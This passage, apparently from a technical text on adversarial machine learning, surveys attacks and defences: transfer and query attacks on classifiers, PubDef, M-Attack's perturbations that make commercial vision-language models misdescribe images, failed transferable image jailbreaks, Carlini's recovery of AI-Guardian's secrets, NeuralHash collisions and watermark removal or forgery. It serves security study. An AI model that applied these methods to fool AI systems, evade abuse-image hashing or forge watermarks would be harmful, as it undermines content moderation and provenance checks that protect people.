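Here eᵢ changes only the i-th pixel value, and h is the size of the change. This takes two queries per pixel value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and about 300,000 for one of 224 by 224 pixels. Practical attacks save queries by changing many pixels at once. Square Attack, the random search included in AutoAttack, reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 36.6% with 100 queries per image and to 0.2% with 1,000.

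The attack becomes harder if the service returns only the winning label, because most small changes to the image leave the label the same. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the perturbation that a label-only attack needed after 1,000 queries. For undefended models it averaged 7/255 on CIFAR-10 and 51/255 on ImageNet, where the change would be easy to see. Withholding the scores therefore protected the ImageNet model considerably, at least against an attacker who stopped at 1,000 queries.

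Operators can also limit the number of queries and watch for long runs of nearly identical pictures. Fenaux and colleagues think rate limits can counter most query attacks, and consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat. This view is more convincing for a login system, which can lock an account after a few failures, than for a public assistant, where an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts.

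### Training against a known pool of surrogates

PubDef is designed specifically to defend against transfer attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker can use every public model for the task, but can't train a new one or send long series of queries. The attacker therefore chooses one public model as a surrogate and one attack algorithm. With *s* surrogates and *a* algorithms, there are only *s*·*a* choices, and the developer knows them all. A white-box attacker, by contrast, can choose any perturbation within the ε limit.

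The researchers treat this as a game in which the attacker tries to lower the target's accuracy and the developer tries to raise it. In a small version with four surrogates and only PGD, the developer trained four models, each against perturbations from a different surrogate, and picked one at random to classify each picture. Each model did well against the perturbations it was trained on and less well against some of the others. When both sides played as well as possible, average accuracy was 73.0%.

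A single model trained against all four surrogates did much better. It scored 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against the four attacks. PubDef trains such a model by solving:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ′, y) ]

The picture perturbed by the i-th attack is xᵢ′, and πᵢ is the weight the developer gives to that attack. Sitawarin and colleagues tried several ways of setting the weights, but picking one attack at random for each training step usually worked about as well as any other.

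PubDef's perturbed pictures come from the public surrogates and, unlike those in ordinary adversarial training, don't depend on the weights θ, so the developer can compute them once and store them. A stored set failed in the earlier linear example only because the attacker could see the new weights, so it remains useful if the weights stay hidden. Storing the pictures also shortens training. Over 50 passes through the training data, PubDef takes about half as long as adversarial training, including the time to compute the pictures.

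The developer needs to train against only part of the pool. For CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues used four surrogates: one ordinary model, two adversarially trained under different limits on the perturbation, and one trained to cope with corrupted images. They used three each for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of tiny photographs instead of ten. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under the most effective of the 264 transfer attacks.

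| Collection | No defence | Adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef beat adversarial training on both measures in all three collections. The comparison used the best adversarially trained models of the same architecture available in 2023. Newer models, such as Bartoldson and colleagues' from 2024, have probably narrowed the gap.

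### Unfamiliar surrogates and leaked weights

PubDef worked well against most surrogates not used in its training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% against the attacks used in training and 88.6% against the most effective of all 264 attacks. The drop was larger on ImageNet, from 70.6% to 63.0%. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that perturbations from different public models are more alike than researchers had expected, so a few examples can represent many of them. Computing each perturbation on four surrogates together didn't help the attacker, as PubDef's accuracy was 91.7% against the best of these combined attacks.

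The results were much worse when the researchers left an entire kind of surrogate out of training.

| Kind of surrogate left out | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Ordinary | 83.4% |
| Adversarially trained, limit on each pixel | 80.6% |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total change | 60.1% |
| Trained on corrupted images | 56.9% |

The most damaging attack always came from the missing kind of model. In the last two rows, PubDef did worse than the adversarially trained model, which scored 68.8%. PubDef therefore generalises well to a new model of a familiar kind, but an attacker who finds an unfamiliar kind may bypass most of its protection.

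The attacker could also build a private surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough money could collect pictures, have the target model label them and train a surrogate on the results, but they did not test this attack. Because the surrogate would learn from the target's labels, it could resemble the target more closely than any public model does.

If the weights leak, PubDef gives no protection. White-box PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. When the model ships inside a product, a buyer can get the weights by taking the software apart. Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier work that reverse-engineered Google's phishing-page filter and Tesla's Autopilot. They recommend PubDef only where the developer can keep the weights secret. After a leak, the developer could train a new model and add the leaked one to the pool of surrogates, which would at least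 take less work than inventing a new defence.

PubDef was also weak against query attacks. After 1,000 Square Attack queries per image, its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for an adversarially trained model. Sitawarin and colleagues then added a little random noise to each submitted picture, which makes it harder for the attacker to tell which changes help. At the stronger of two noise levels, PubDef scored 79.8% and the adversarially trained model 78.9%. PubDef's remaining advantage was mostly on clean pictures, where it scored 88.9% and the other model 85.0%. An attacker can still get around the noise by sending the same picture repeatedly and averaging the scores, but this takes more queries.

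### Surrogates that match the defence

Many published tests of transfer attacks use only undefended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues checked whether this makes defended models look safer than they are. They collected 92 undefended and 89 defended models, set aside a few as surrogates and attacked the rest, with an ε of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows the average error rates they reported over the nine attacks.

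| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

Attacks on defended models worked better when the surrogate was also defended. For CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.6 percentage points to the defended target's error rate, while the best from a defended surrogate added 17.2, or 3.73 times as many. For ImageNet the ratio was 2.15. The surrogate didn't need to have the same defence as the target, and the surrogate's robustness made no consistent difference.

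These ratios sound more alarming than the error rates behind them, since the defended CIFAR-10 models still classified about 70% of photographs correctly after the strongest transfer attack. Sitawarin and colleagues had already avoided the flaw that Fenaux and colleagues describe. Half of the models in their pool were robustly trained, so PubDef's high scores don't come from testing with the wrong surrogates.

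Fenaux and colleagues also ask whether a developer should hide the fact that a model has a defence. For one attack on ImageNet, VNI-FGSM, the error rates were:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the developer announces that the model is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and gets an error rate of 36.41%. If the developer says nothing and sometimes uses an undefended model, the attacker can't be sure which surrogate to use. The developer should use the undefended model with a probability q that makes both surrogates equally effective:

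58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Across the nine attacks and two datasets, the largest reduction was 1.04 points, and in seven of the 18 cases there was no reduction. When the attacker could choose the best attack for the situation, secrecy lowered the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not lower it on CIFAR-10.

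Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency about defences can harm security. Their figures support this, but the harm is too small to justify much secrecy. Even this small benefit from secrecy requires the developer to leave the model undefended about a fifth of the time. Their game also allows the attacker only one attempt, whereas someone who can send two pictures can try both kinds of surrogate.

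### Changing what a closed model sees

Users of commercial vision-language models can't see the weights, and the developers reveal little about the training. These models are also much larger than any classifier in the tests above, and they answer in sentences, which may make a perturbation computed on a small public model less likely to transfer to them. Early attempts had limited success. One method, SSA-CWA, succeeded 22% of the time against Google's Bard.

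Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined why such attempts failed. The perturbations resembled uniform noise, with few recognisable details of the attacker's target image. In some cases the models detected something unusual and described the image as "blurry" or "abstract", but they did not describe the target image.

The researchers' own method, M-Attack, adjusts a picture so that public encoders give it an embedding similar to that of a target picture. This resembles Zini and colleagues' attack on the encoders of open models, but M-Attack has to work on encoders that weren't used to make the perturbation. It therefore uses several versions of CLIP as surrogates and compares a different random part of the picture at each step. This prevents the perturbation from being one overall pattern that suits a single surrogate, so details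 of the target picture build up in many places.

A comparison of matching methods supports this explanation. Perturbations computed on whole pictures brought the surrogates' embeddings closest together but transferred worst to commercial models, because they had overfitted to the surrogates. In March 2025, Li and colleagues reported success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. An attack succeeded if the model described the attacker's chosen picture instead of the one a person would see.

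Much the same team improved the method in 2026. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that the gradients from one step to the next were almost unrelated, even when the two random parts overlapped heavily. Many image encoders divide a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so a slight shift changes the contents of every patch and can change the gradient completely. The new version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from K parts of the picture before each step. This limits the variance to:

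σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of a single gradient and ρ is the average correlation between the errors in different gradients. If ρ is 0.1, averaging ten gradients reduces the limit from σ² to 0.19σ², but averaging 100 reduces it only to about 0.11σ². The new version also aims at several related pictures instead of one, reuses earlier gradients, and has a more varied set of surrogates.

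The paper first appeared in February 2026, and its current version includes results for models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 97% | 60% | 61% |

M-Attack computes perturbations without using the target model, so a lower success rate against a newer model should mainly reflect a change in the model. OpenAI's models seem to have become harder to fool since 2025, when the original method succeeded more than 90% of the time. OpenAI may have trained them on published attacks, or the improvement may have come from better encoders or more training data. The revised attack reversed about two-fifths of the drop in success rate without access to the models' weights. The high success rates against Claude Sonnet 5.5 show that a recent, capable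 model can still resist these perturbations poorly.

### Why image jailbreaks are harder to transfer

Researchers in 2024 got very different results when they tried to transfer image jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a search for universal image jailbreaks, each of which works with many different requests. Despite considerable effort, the researchers found none that transferred broadly among the more than 40 open vision-language models they studied.

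An adversarial image had some success on a second model when both models started from the same weights and the second had only been trained further or on additional data. The researchers found no transfer between models trained in one stage and models trained in two. They conclude that transfer depends heavily on how a model passes information from its image encoder to its language model.

This fits with the success of M-Attack, which has a different goal. To make a model describe a dog as a horse, an attacker has to change how the encoder represents the picture. The language model then describes a horse as it normally would. Encoders trained on large collections of captioned pictures all learn what horses look like, so a perturbation that produces horse-like features in several of them has a good chance of working on another.

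The language model, not the encoder, refuses requests, so a jailbreak has to change the language model's behaviour. The encoder's output reaches the language model through a connecting layer that the developer trained for that particular model, so an image that pushes one language model towards compliance may have no effect on another. There are also very many ways to adjust an image's pixels to make one model comply, and most of them may exploit peculiarities of that model. The 2024 researchers suggest this as a possible reason for the failures.

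Their results don't prove that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. Earlier researchers had used other models to compute strings of text that jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, and a better method might do the same with images. M-Attack doesn't show that such image jailbreaks are possible, because a model that misdescribes a picture may still refuse harmful requests. But a wrong description can do harm without a jailbreak, for example when a platform relies on the model to find forbidden pictures.

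### Keys that alter the image

In 2018, Taran and colleagues proposed adding a secret key to an image classifier. The key selects a transformation of the image, and the developer trains the model on the transformed images. An attacker may know the algorithm and the training data but not the key.

Suppose the key determines the order in which the system shuffles the pixels in a black-and-white image of a digit. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, which can be arranged in more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ ways, so nobody will guess the order. To change the key, the developer picks a new order and retrains the model.

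This key would not protect the linear model that told cats from dogs. Shuffling the pixels moves each value to a new position, and training gives that position the weight the old one would have had. The whole system then gives the same answer to each picture as it would without the key, so a perturbation computed on an ordinary surrogate works just as well. Shuffling has more effect on networks that use patterns among neighbouring pixels, because it destroys those patterns. This usually makes the networks less accurate too.

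A query attack doesn't need the key for either kind of network. The attacker can estimate the gradient of the complete system, including the secret transformation, by changing the input and measuring how the system's answers change. If brightening one pixel lowers the score, the attacker can use that result without knowing where the system has moved the pixel.

### How Carlini broke AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian, which Zhu, Zhang and Chen presented at a leading security conference in 2023, uses a secret with three parts. A mask M marks some pixels to keep and others to discard. A pattern Z fills the discarded pixels. A permutation P assigns each label a different one, so that "3" might become "7". The system transforms a picture x into:

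t(x) = M · x + (1 − M) · Z

M is 1 for a pixel the system keeps and 0 for one it replaces. The developer trains a single network f to give the correct label y for ordinary pictures and P(y) for transformed ones. To classify a picture, the system transforms it, runs f and reverses the permutation P. The developer can publish f and keep the three secrets on a server. Zhu and colleagues argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to get them.

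Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three without doing so. He used the weights of f and the scores that the protected system returned for any submitted picture, both of which the original paper allowed an attacker to have.

He found the mask by comparing the system's scores for a completely black picture with its scores for pictures that had a single bright pixel. If the scores were identical, the system had discarded the bright pixel, so that pixel belonged to the mask. For handwritten digits this took one query for each of the 784 pixels, plus one for the black picture.

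Carlini found the permutation without querying the protected system. Because the developer had trained f to output P(y) when the input contained the secret pattern, a small perturbation could push f from y to P(y) much more easily than to any other label. He ran a short PGD attack for every pair of labels and, for each starting label, picked the target label that was easiest to reach.

Once he had the mask and the permutation, he searched for the pattern by gradient descent, adjusting a trial pattern until f, with that pattern in place, gave the same scores as the protected system. Each answer contained ten scores, so 78 pictures were enough, and he could reuse answers from the search for the mask.

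Carlini tested each step on 100 models with different secrets and recovered the secrets perfectly every time. He then attacked the models AI-Guardian's developers had released. With an ε of 0.25, he got the label he wanted for 92% of pictures and reduced the system's accuracy to 0%, although the developers had claimed 98% robustness. They had shared their code and discussed the defence with him, and they acknowledged that his attack succeeded.

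If the system had returned only a label, finding the mask would have been harder, because one bright pixel on a black picture rarely changes the label. An attacker could instead start from a picture on the border between two labels, where one pixel might change the result, but finding such pictures would take extra queries. Even with only labels, an attacker could recover the permutation from the published weights. Carlini also developed an attack that used no queries and worked well, though not as well as the one he published in full.

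He had expected the defence to fail because some of its reported results were impossible or nearly so. The developers reported that attacks with an ε of 2.0 succeeded less than 30% of the time, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. An attacker with that much freedom can replace the picture with any other. They also reported that an attacker who replaced the central 90% of a picture would succeed less than 15% of the time. Researchers had already learned to look for these signs of a weak test in defences that mask gradients.

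GPT-4 wrote all the code for the attack from Carlini's instructions. Carlini came up with the ideas for the successful attack, and he says he would have written the code faster himself. But once he had worked out the attack, the programming was no longer much of an obstacle.

### When a key is a real key

A secret counts as a key if the developer chooses it at random from a very large number of possibilities, can replace it easily and can let people query the system without revealing it. AI-Guardian seems to meet the first condition, because 784 pixels allow 2⁷⁸⁴ different masks, or about 10²³⁶. But Carlini needed only 785 queries to find the mask, because he could test each pixel separately. A sound cipher gives no sign that a guess is close, so the attacker has to find the entire key at once.

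The number of possible secrets wasn't clearly defined either. Carlini points out that AI-Guardian's developers advised users to "try different patterns" but gave no procedure for choosing one at random. Without one, users may pick similar patterns, and nobody can work out how hard the secret is to guess. Replacing the secret also took a lot of work, since the developer had to train f again each time.

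PubDef's weights do better on the last condition, because a thousand queries were enough to fool the model but not to reproduce its weights exactly. The weights are still not a key, because a developer can't easily replace them.

Even a real key may not protect a classifier, because the same perturbation may work under most keys. An attacker could then cause a wrong label without knowing the key, whereas someone who intercepts an encrypted message needs the key to read it. A developer can test for this by training models with many different keys, computing a perturbation that fools most of them and trying it on a model with a new key. If it fools the new model too, replacing the key won't help, however many possible keys there are. Carlini notes that AI-Guardian's developers did not try this kind of attack.

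## Secret image detectors: hash matching and watermarks

AI-Guardian's secrets could be recovered because anyone could send it a picture and read the scores. Some image detectors give outsiders no scores. A platform that checks uploads against a list of illegal pictures does not tell the uploader which ones matched, and a company that puts an invisible mark in its AI-generated images can keep its detection program private. Without this feedback, an attacker has to guess whether a perturbation worked.

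### A short code for every picture

A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image. Resizing or compressing the image barely changes the code. A platform can compute the hash of each upload and compare it with the hashes of known images. Platforms mainly use this to find copies of known child sexual abuse images, using hash lists from organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

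A cryptographic hash also turns a file into a short code, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. This makes it useful for checking that nobody has altered a file, but it can't be used to find a resized copy.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how Apple's program NeuralHash computes its code. A neural network first reduces the picture to a vector z of 128 numbers. Apple trained the network to give nearby vectors to a picture and an altered copy of it, and distant vectors to different pictures. The program then multiplies z by a fixed table of numbers, B, and keeps only the signs of the results:

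hᵢ = 1 if (B·z)ᵢ > 0, otherwise 0, for i = 1 to 96

Each bit records which side of a dividing plane the vector lies on. If the vectors have only two numbers, the planes are lines. Suppose there are three lines: the vertical axis, the horizontal axis and the diagonal y = x. A picture at (3, 1) is right of the vertical axis (1), above the horizontal axis (1) and below the diagonal (0), so its code is 110. A compressed copy at (2.9, 1.1) is on the same side of each line, so it gets the same code. A different picture at (−2, 1) is left of the vertical axis and above the other two lines, so its code is 011.

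### NeuralHash in August 2021

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced its plan for iPhones to compute the NeuralHash of each photo being uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online storage, and compare it with an encrypted list of codes on the phone. Apple claimed that the error rate would be less than one in a trillion accounts per year (MacRumors, 2021). The next day, Apple held a briefing to answer its critics and denied that the tool was a backdoor (Gurman, 2021, *Apple says new feature to find child abuse images doesn't create a backdoor*).

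On 13 August 2021, Apple released a review of the ways people might attack its CSAM detection system (MacRumors, *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document*, 2021). The review described several safeguards (Apple, 2021). The phone would not learn whether a photo matched. Apple's servers could read the results only after an account had about 30 matches, and would then see only reduced versions of the matching photos. A second, independent perceptual hash would check those on the server, and human reviewers would look at any that remained before anyone reported the user.

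A few days later, someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar posted a working copy of NeuralHash, which was already on people's phones. Gizmodo reported that Ygvar had found it as deliberately obscured code in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's software, and had rebuilt it in Python. The Verge, as quoted by OSNews, dates the post to Tuesday 17 August, while Motherboard, as quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), gives Wednesday 18 August.

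Within hours, Cory Cornelius used the code to produce a collision, two different pictures with the same NeuralHash. Apple told Motherboard that the extracted version was not the final one. The cryptographer Matthew Green expected the final version to have collisions too. In a call with reporters, Apple said that the second hash on its servers, whose details were not public, would catch such pictures before they reached a human reviewer.

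By 19 August Roboflow, a computer-vision company, had searched the ImageNet photographs for accidental collisions and found two pairs of different pictures that shared a code. By 8 September a web page displayed kitten pictures that somebody had altered to share the code of a picture of a dog.

The second hash appears in the review of 13 August, before the collision. This is evidence against some observers' suspicion that Apple invented the hash in response, although Apple had not mentioned it in the original announcement. The review states that the second hash is there to reject pictures "adversarially perturbed" to match. This also weakens a criticism in Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021), that Apple never seemed to consider how adversaries would treat the system as a whole.

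The extraction also did not defeat a secret that Apple claimed to rely on. The company invited security researchers to inspect the code because it wanted users to trust that the phone compared photos only with the official list.

### Why 96 bits do not stop a deliberate match

NeuralHash has 2⁹⁶ possible codes, or about 8 × 10²⁸. If it spread pictures evenly over them, the chance of any collision among a million pictures would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Roboflow found two collisions in ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures, so the spread is far from even.

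Apple did not assume that they were. It compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. For safety it then assumed a rate of one in a million, over 30 times worse. At that rate, a library of a million photographs would have one false match on average. If false matches occur independently, the chance of at least 30 is roughly:

e⁻¹ / 30! ≈ 10⁻³³

False matches are not quite independent, because people take bursts of nearly identical photographs, and one false match may bring others with it. But the estimate of 10⁻³³ could be too low by many orders of magnitude and still be below one in a trillion.

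This arithmetic assumes that matches happen by chance, so it does not apply to an attacker who creates one deliberately. A cryptographic hash gives no sign that a file is close to producing the right code, so an attacker who wants a particular 96-bit code would have to try about 2⁹⁶ files. A perceptual hash has to give similar pictures similar codes, so an attacker can tell whether a change has brought a picture closer to the code she wants. If she has the network's weights, she can also see the 96 numbers whose signs determine the bits. Each number gives the distance to a dividing plane, and she can compute how each pixel affects it. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* gives a similar explanation of the weakness and doubts whether anyone can design a perceptual hash without it.

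Struppek and colleagues measured how much this helps. They extracted the network and the table B from a Mac, and used the codes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the secret list. They then tried to alter each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs so that its code exactly matched the nearest one on the stand-in list, and succeeded for 90.81% of them, after an average of 1,190 steps. Most of the altered pictures had patches of colour, sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

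Doubling the code to 192 bits would square the number of possible codes but only double the number of values an attacker has to control, so it would help less than the increase in possible codes suggests. The extra constraints might make the changes to the image more visible, though.

The attacker does need a code from the list, which Apple encrypted. Educated Guesswork expected at least some codes to leak, because anyone who has a listed picture and the program can compute its code. Struppek and colleagues also reported that slight changes to a picture can prevent a match, which requires no access to the list. The second hash doesn't stop this, because Apple would apply it only to pictures that had already matched.

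### What the second hash could do

Apple's second hash was better protected than the first because it ran only on Apple's servers. Outsiders could not extract a copy from a phone, or send it test pictures and see the results. Apple could also replace it without updating anyone's phone, then use the new hash to check pictures that an attacker had already planted and could no longer revise. NCMEC would have to compute new codes for its list, since Apple does not hold the listed pictures.

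The second hash also has to make different mistakes from the first. Educated Guesswork gives the example of running the NeuralHash through a cryptographic hash, which is a bad choice because any two pictures that collide under NeuralHash still collide, even though the new codes look nothing like the old ones.

Suppose an attacker plants 30 pictures that match under NeuralHash. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of also matching under the second hash, almost certainly none will reach a reviewer. If the two hashes rely on similar features, so that a tenth of the forgeries also match under the second, about three will. The reviewers should see that the pictures are harmless, but enough of them could overwhelm the reviewers.

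Roboflow tested CLIP on a published collision, as a stand-in for Apple's second check. CLIP linked the real picture to words about dogs and the artificial one to words such as "generated". This is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody had made the artificial picture to fool CLIP. An attacker who guessed which second model Apple used could try to fool both the hash and that model at once.

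Secrecy also made this system harder to evaluate, because researchers could inspect the program on the phone but had to trust Apple's account of the one on the server. Educated Guesswork suggested that Apple publish statistics on how often the two hashes make the same mistakes, which would let outsiders judge the server's check without seeing it.

### PhotoDNA and PDQ

Microsoft and Meta made opposite choices about publishing their hashes.

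| Program | Released | Length of code | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA (Microsoft) | 2009 | 1,152 bits | Not public |
| PDQ (Meta) | 2019 | 256 bits | Public |

*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that more than 70 companies use PhotoDNA, including Cloudflare and Dropbox. It also says researchers had not thoroughly studied how well PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash resist attacks, mainly because the programs were fairly new and had no public source code. Neither reason fits PDQ very well. PhotoDNA was already 15 years old, so the lack of public code is the more likely reason in its case.

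Outsiders could test PDQ in the year it came out. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) found that it matched resized and converted pictures almost perfectly. Even in the worst case, the hash changed by only a fifteenth of the distance at which a match fails. Other researchers later showed that they could generate adversarial images for PDQ when they had full access to the algorithm.

Researchers eventually tested PhotoDNA even though its code is closed. According to the 2024 paper, one group evaluated both programs and found that neither was robust, whether the attacker wanted a particular hash or only a different one. Such attacks can succeed with only black-box access to the program. Kerckhoffs's objection to secret cipher machines applies to a program that more than 70 companies use, because a copy or description might leak from any of them.

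Secrecy seems to have reduced the number of published tests of PhotoDNA and probably delayed attacks on it somewhat. That delay may matter a lot against a person who has no copy of the program and never learns whether an upload matched. The published studies cannot settle this, because they measure what researchers can do when they have a copy.

Microsoft also claimed at first that nobody could reconstruct a picture from its PhotoDNA code, which outsiders found hard to check. The claim matters because companies share lists of these codes. One study has since concluded that the codes resist attempts to work out what kind of picture they came from, but other findings contradict this.

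### What a watermark's owner can hide

Unlike hashing, which doesn't change the picture, invisible watermarking adds a perturbation so that a detector can recognise the picture later. A program called an encoder adds the watermark, and a decoder looks for it. AI companies use watermarks to identify pictures that their models generated. An attacker may want to remove the watermark from an AI-generated picture, or to forge one on a genuine photograph so that it looks AI-generated.

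The owner can hide the method, the key or the detector. A simple watermark makes the difference clear. The encoder raises or lowers every pixel of a 500 by 500 picture by one brightness step, following a secret list k of +1s and −1s. The decoder computes:

s = (1/n) · Σ kᵢ · xᵢ

Here n is the number of pixels, 250,000, and xᵢ is the brightness of the i-th pixel measured from mid-grey. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps, s will usually be within 0.1 or 0.2 of zero. The mark raises s by exactly 1, which the decoder can easily detect.

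The method is to add one step up or down, and an owner who follows Kerckhoffs's principle can publish it while keeping the key, k, secret. An attacker who knows the method but not the key might add a random pattern, but this would change s by only about 0.002. The detector is the decoder together with its answers. If an attacker can submit pictures and read s, she can find each kᵢ by brightening one pixel and seeing whether s rises, which is how Carlini found AI-Guardian's mask.

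A key protects a watermark better against forgery than against removal. An attacker needs to know the pattern to forge the mark, but may need only an image-editing model like those Pleimling and colleagues used to remove it. Such a model works equally well whatever the key is.

### A contest with two levels of knowledge

"Erasing the Invisible", a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, came close to measuring the value of keeping a watermarking method secret. In each of its two tracks, entrants tried to remove the watermarks from 300 pictures while keeping the pictures in good condition. Entrants in the "beige-box" track knew the watermarking algorithms but not their parameters, while those in the black-box track knew nothing about the watermarks.

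*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) gives the final results. The organisers set their detector to flag one unmarked picture in a thousand. The table shows the share of marks it could still find.

| Place | Method known | Nothing known |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Second | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Third | 12.7% | 8.7% |

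Shamshad and colleagues won both tracks. They left 11 of 300 marks (3.7%) when they knew the method and 13 (4.3%) when they did not, so on these figures hiding the method saved two marks. Their pictures were also slightly less degraded in the black-box track, which gave them a better overall score there. Another team, from Sharif, left 12.7% of the marks when it knew the method and 6.3% when it did not.

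Knowing less about the watermarks probably didn't help entrants. The known methods were modified versions of two published watermarks, StegaStamp and TreeRing, and the black-box track may have used different marks that were easier to remove. A cleaner experiment would give two groups of entrants the same pictures and tell only one group the method.

The black-box entrants also had some information to work with. They could submit their pictures for scoring up to five times a day, and the winners could study traces that the marks left in the pictures. The owner of a real watermark can refuse to score an attacker's attempts, but the marked pictures have to circulate. The contest therefore provides little evidence about a system with a fully closed detector, but it gives good reason to doubt that keeping the method secret adds much protection when the pictures are available and attackers get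 even occasional feedback.

### Estimating a pattern that many pictures share

In the simple watermark, the same list k marks every picture. Anyone who collects enough marked pictures can average them pixel by pixel. The contents differ and gradually cancel, while the pattern is the same every time and stays:

average = (contents averaged over K pictures) + k

If brightness at a pixel varies by 50 steps between pictures, the contents averaged over K pictures vary by 50/√K steps. With 64 pictures that is about 6 steps, which still hides a mark of one step. With 10,000 it is half a step, and the attacker would read about 98% of the signs in k correctly without access to the encoder, the decoder or the key.

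Bartolucci, Masi and Lisanti (2024), in *Perturb, Attend, Detect and Localize (PADL)*, showed that a better method than averaging needs far fewer pictures. The marks they studied have a different purpose, which is to reveal when a genuine photograph has been manipulated. A newspaper, for example, adds a hidden pattern to a photograph before publishing it. If someone later manipulates the photograph with an image generator, the pattern breaks and the detector reports the change. Removing the pattern doesn't help an attacker, because a picture without it does not count as genuine, so she wants to add a valid pattern to a manipulated picture instead.

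MaLP, a 2023 system, chose its patterns from a small fixed set. Bartolucci and colleagues trained a network to separate the pattern from the contents of a few protected photographs, without access to the detector or to unprotected copies of the same photographs. They then added the estimated pattern to new pictures and counted how many the detector accepted as protected.

| Protected photographs used | MaLP | PADL | PADL, adaptive attack |
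|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 97.1% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 97.9% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 97.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

An estimate of the secret pattern from four photographs was enough to defeat MaLP, even though the estimate was not very accurate. Its average similarity to the true pattern was 0.76, on a scale where 1 means that the two patterns have the same shape.

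PADL is the researchers' own system, and computes a different pattern for each photograph from the photograph itself. If the patterns have nothing in common, averaging them leaves almost nothing, and what an attacker learns from 64 photographs does not help her with the next. Getting a network to produce such varied patterns took some care. Bartolucci and colleagues added this penalty during training:

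Σ max(cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ), 0), summed over pairs of photographs i and j

Δᵢ is the pattern for photograph i, and the cosine is 1 for patterns of the same shape, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. In an earlier version without the "max", the network learned only two patterns, each the opposite of the other. The positive and negative cosines cancelled, so the penalty was low, but an attacker would have had only two patterns to find. The "max" counts negative cosines as zero, so opposite patterns no longer offset the penalty for repeated ones.

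The adaptive attack in the last column looks for a set of patterns instead of one. It did no better, but it came from PADL's developers, and it still tried to estimate the patterns from protected photographs alone. An attacker with both the original and protected versions could try to learn the process that generates the patterns, as LightShed did for art cloaks. An attacker who can run PADL's encoder doesn't need to learn that process, because she can use the encoder to protect a manipulated picture. Varying the pattern by image therefore makes it safer to publish protected photographs, but the encoder still has to stay private.

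PADL's marks are also fragile. When training had not included JPEG compression or random noise, either could make a genuine photograph look manipulated. Social networks often compress uploads, so a newspaper could be falsely accused of manipulating its own pictures.

### Google's threat model for SynthID

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermark that Google puts on its AI-generated pictures. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, and trusted testers could use a service that checks for the mark. SynthID has to survive everyday editing, whereas PADL's patterns have to break when someone manipulates the picture. SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, hides 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

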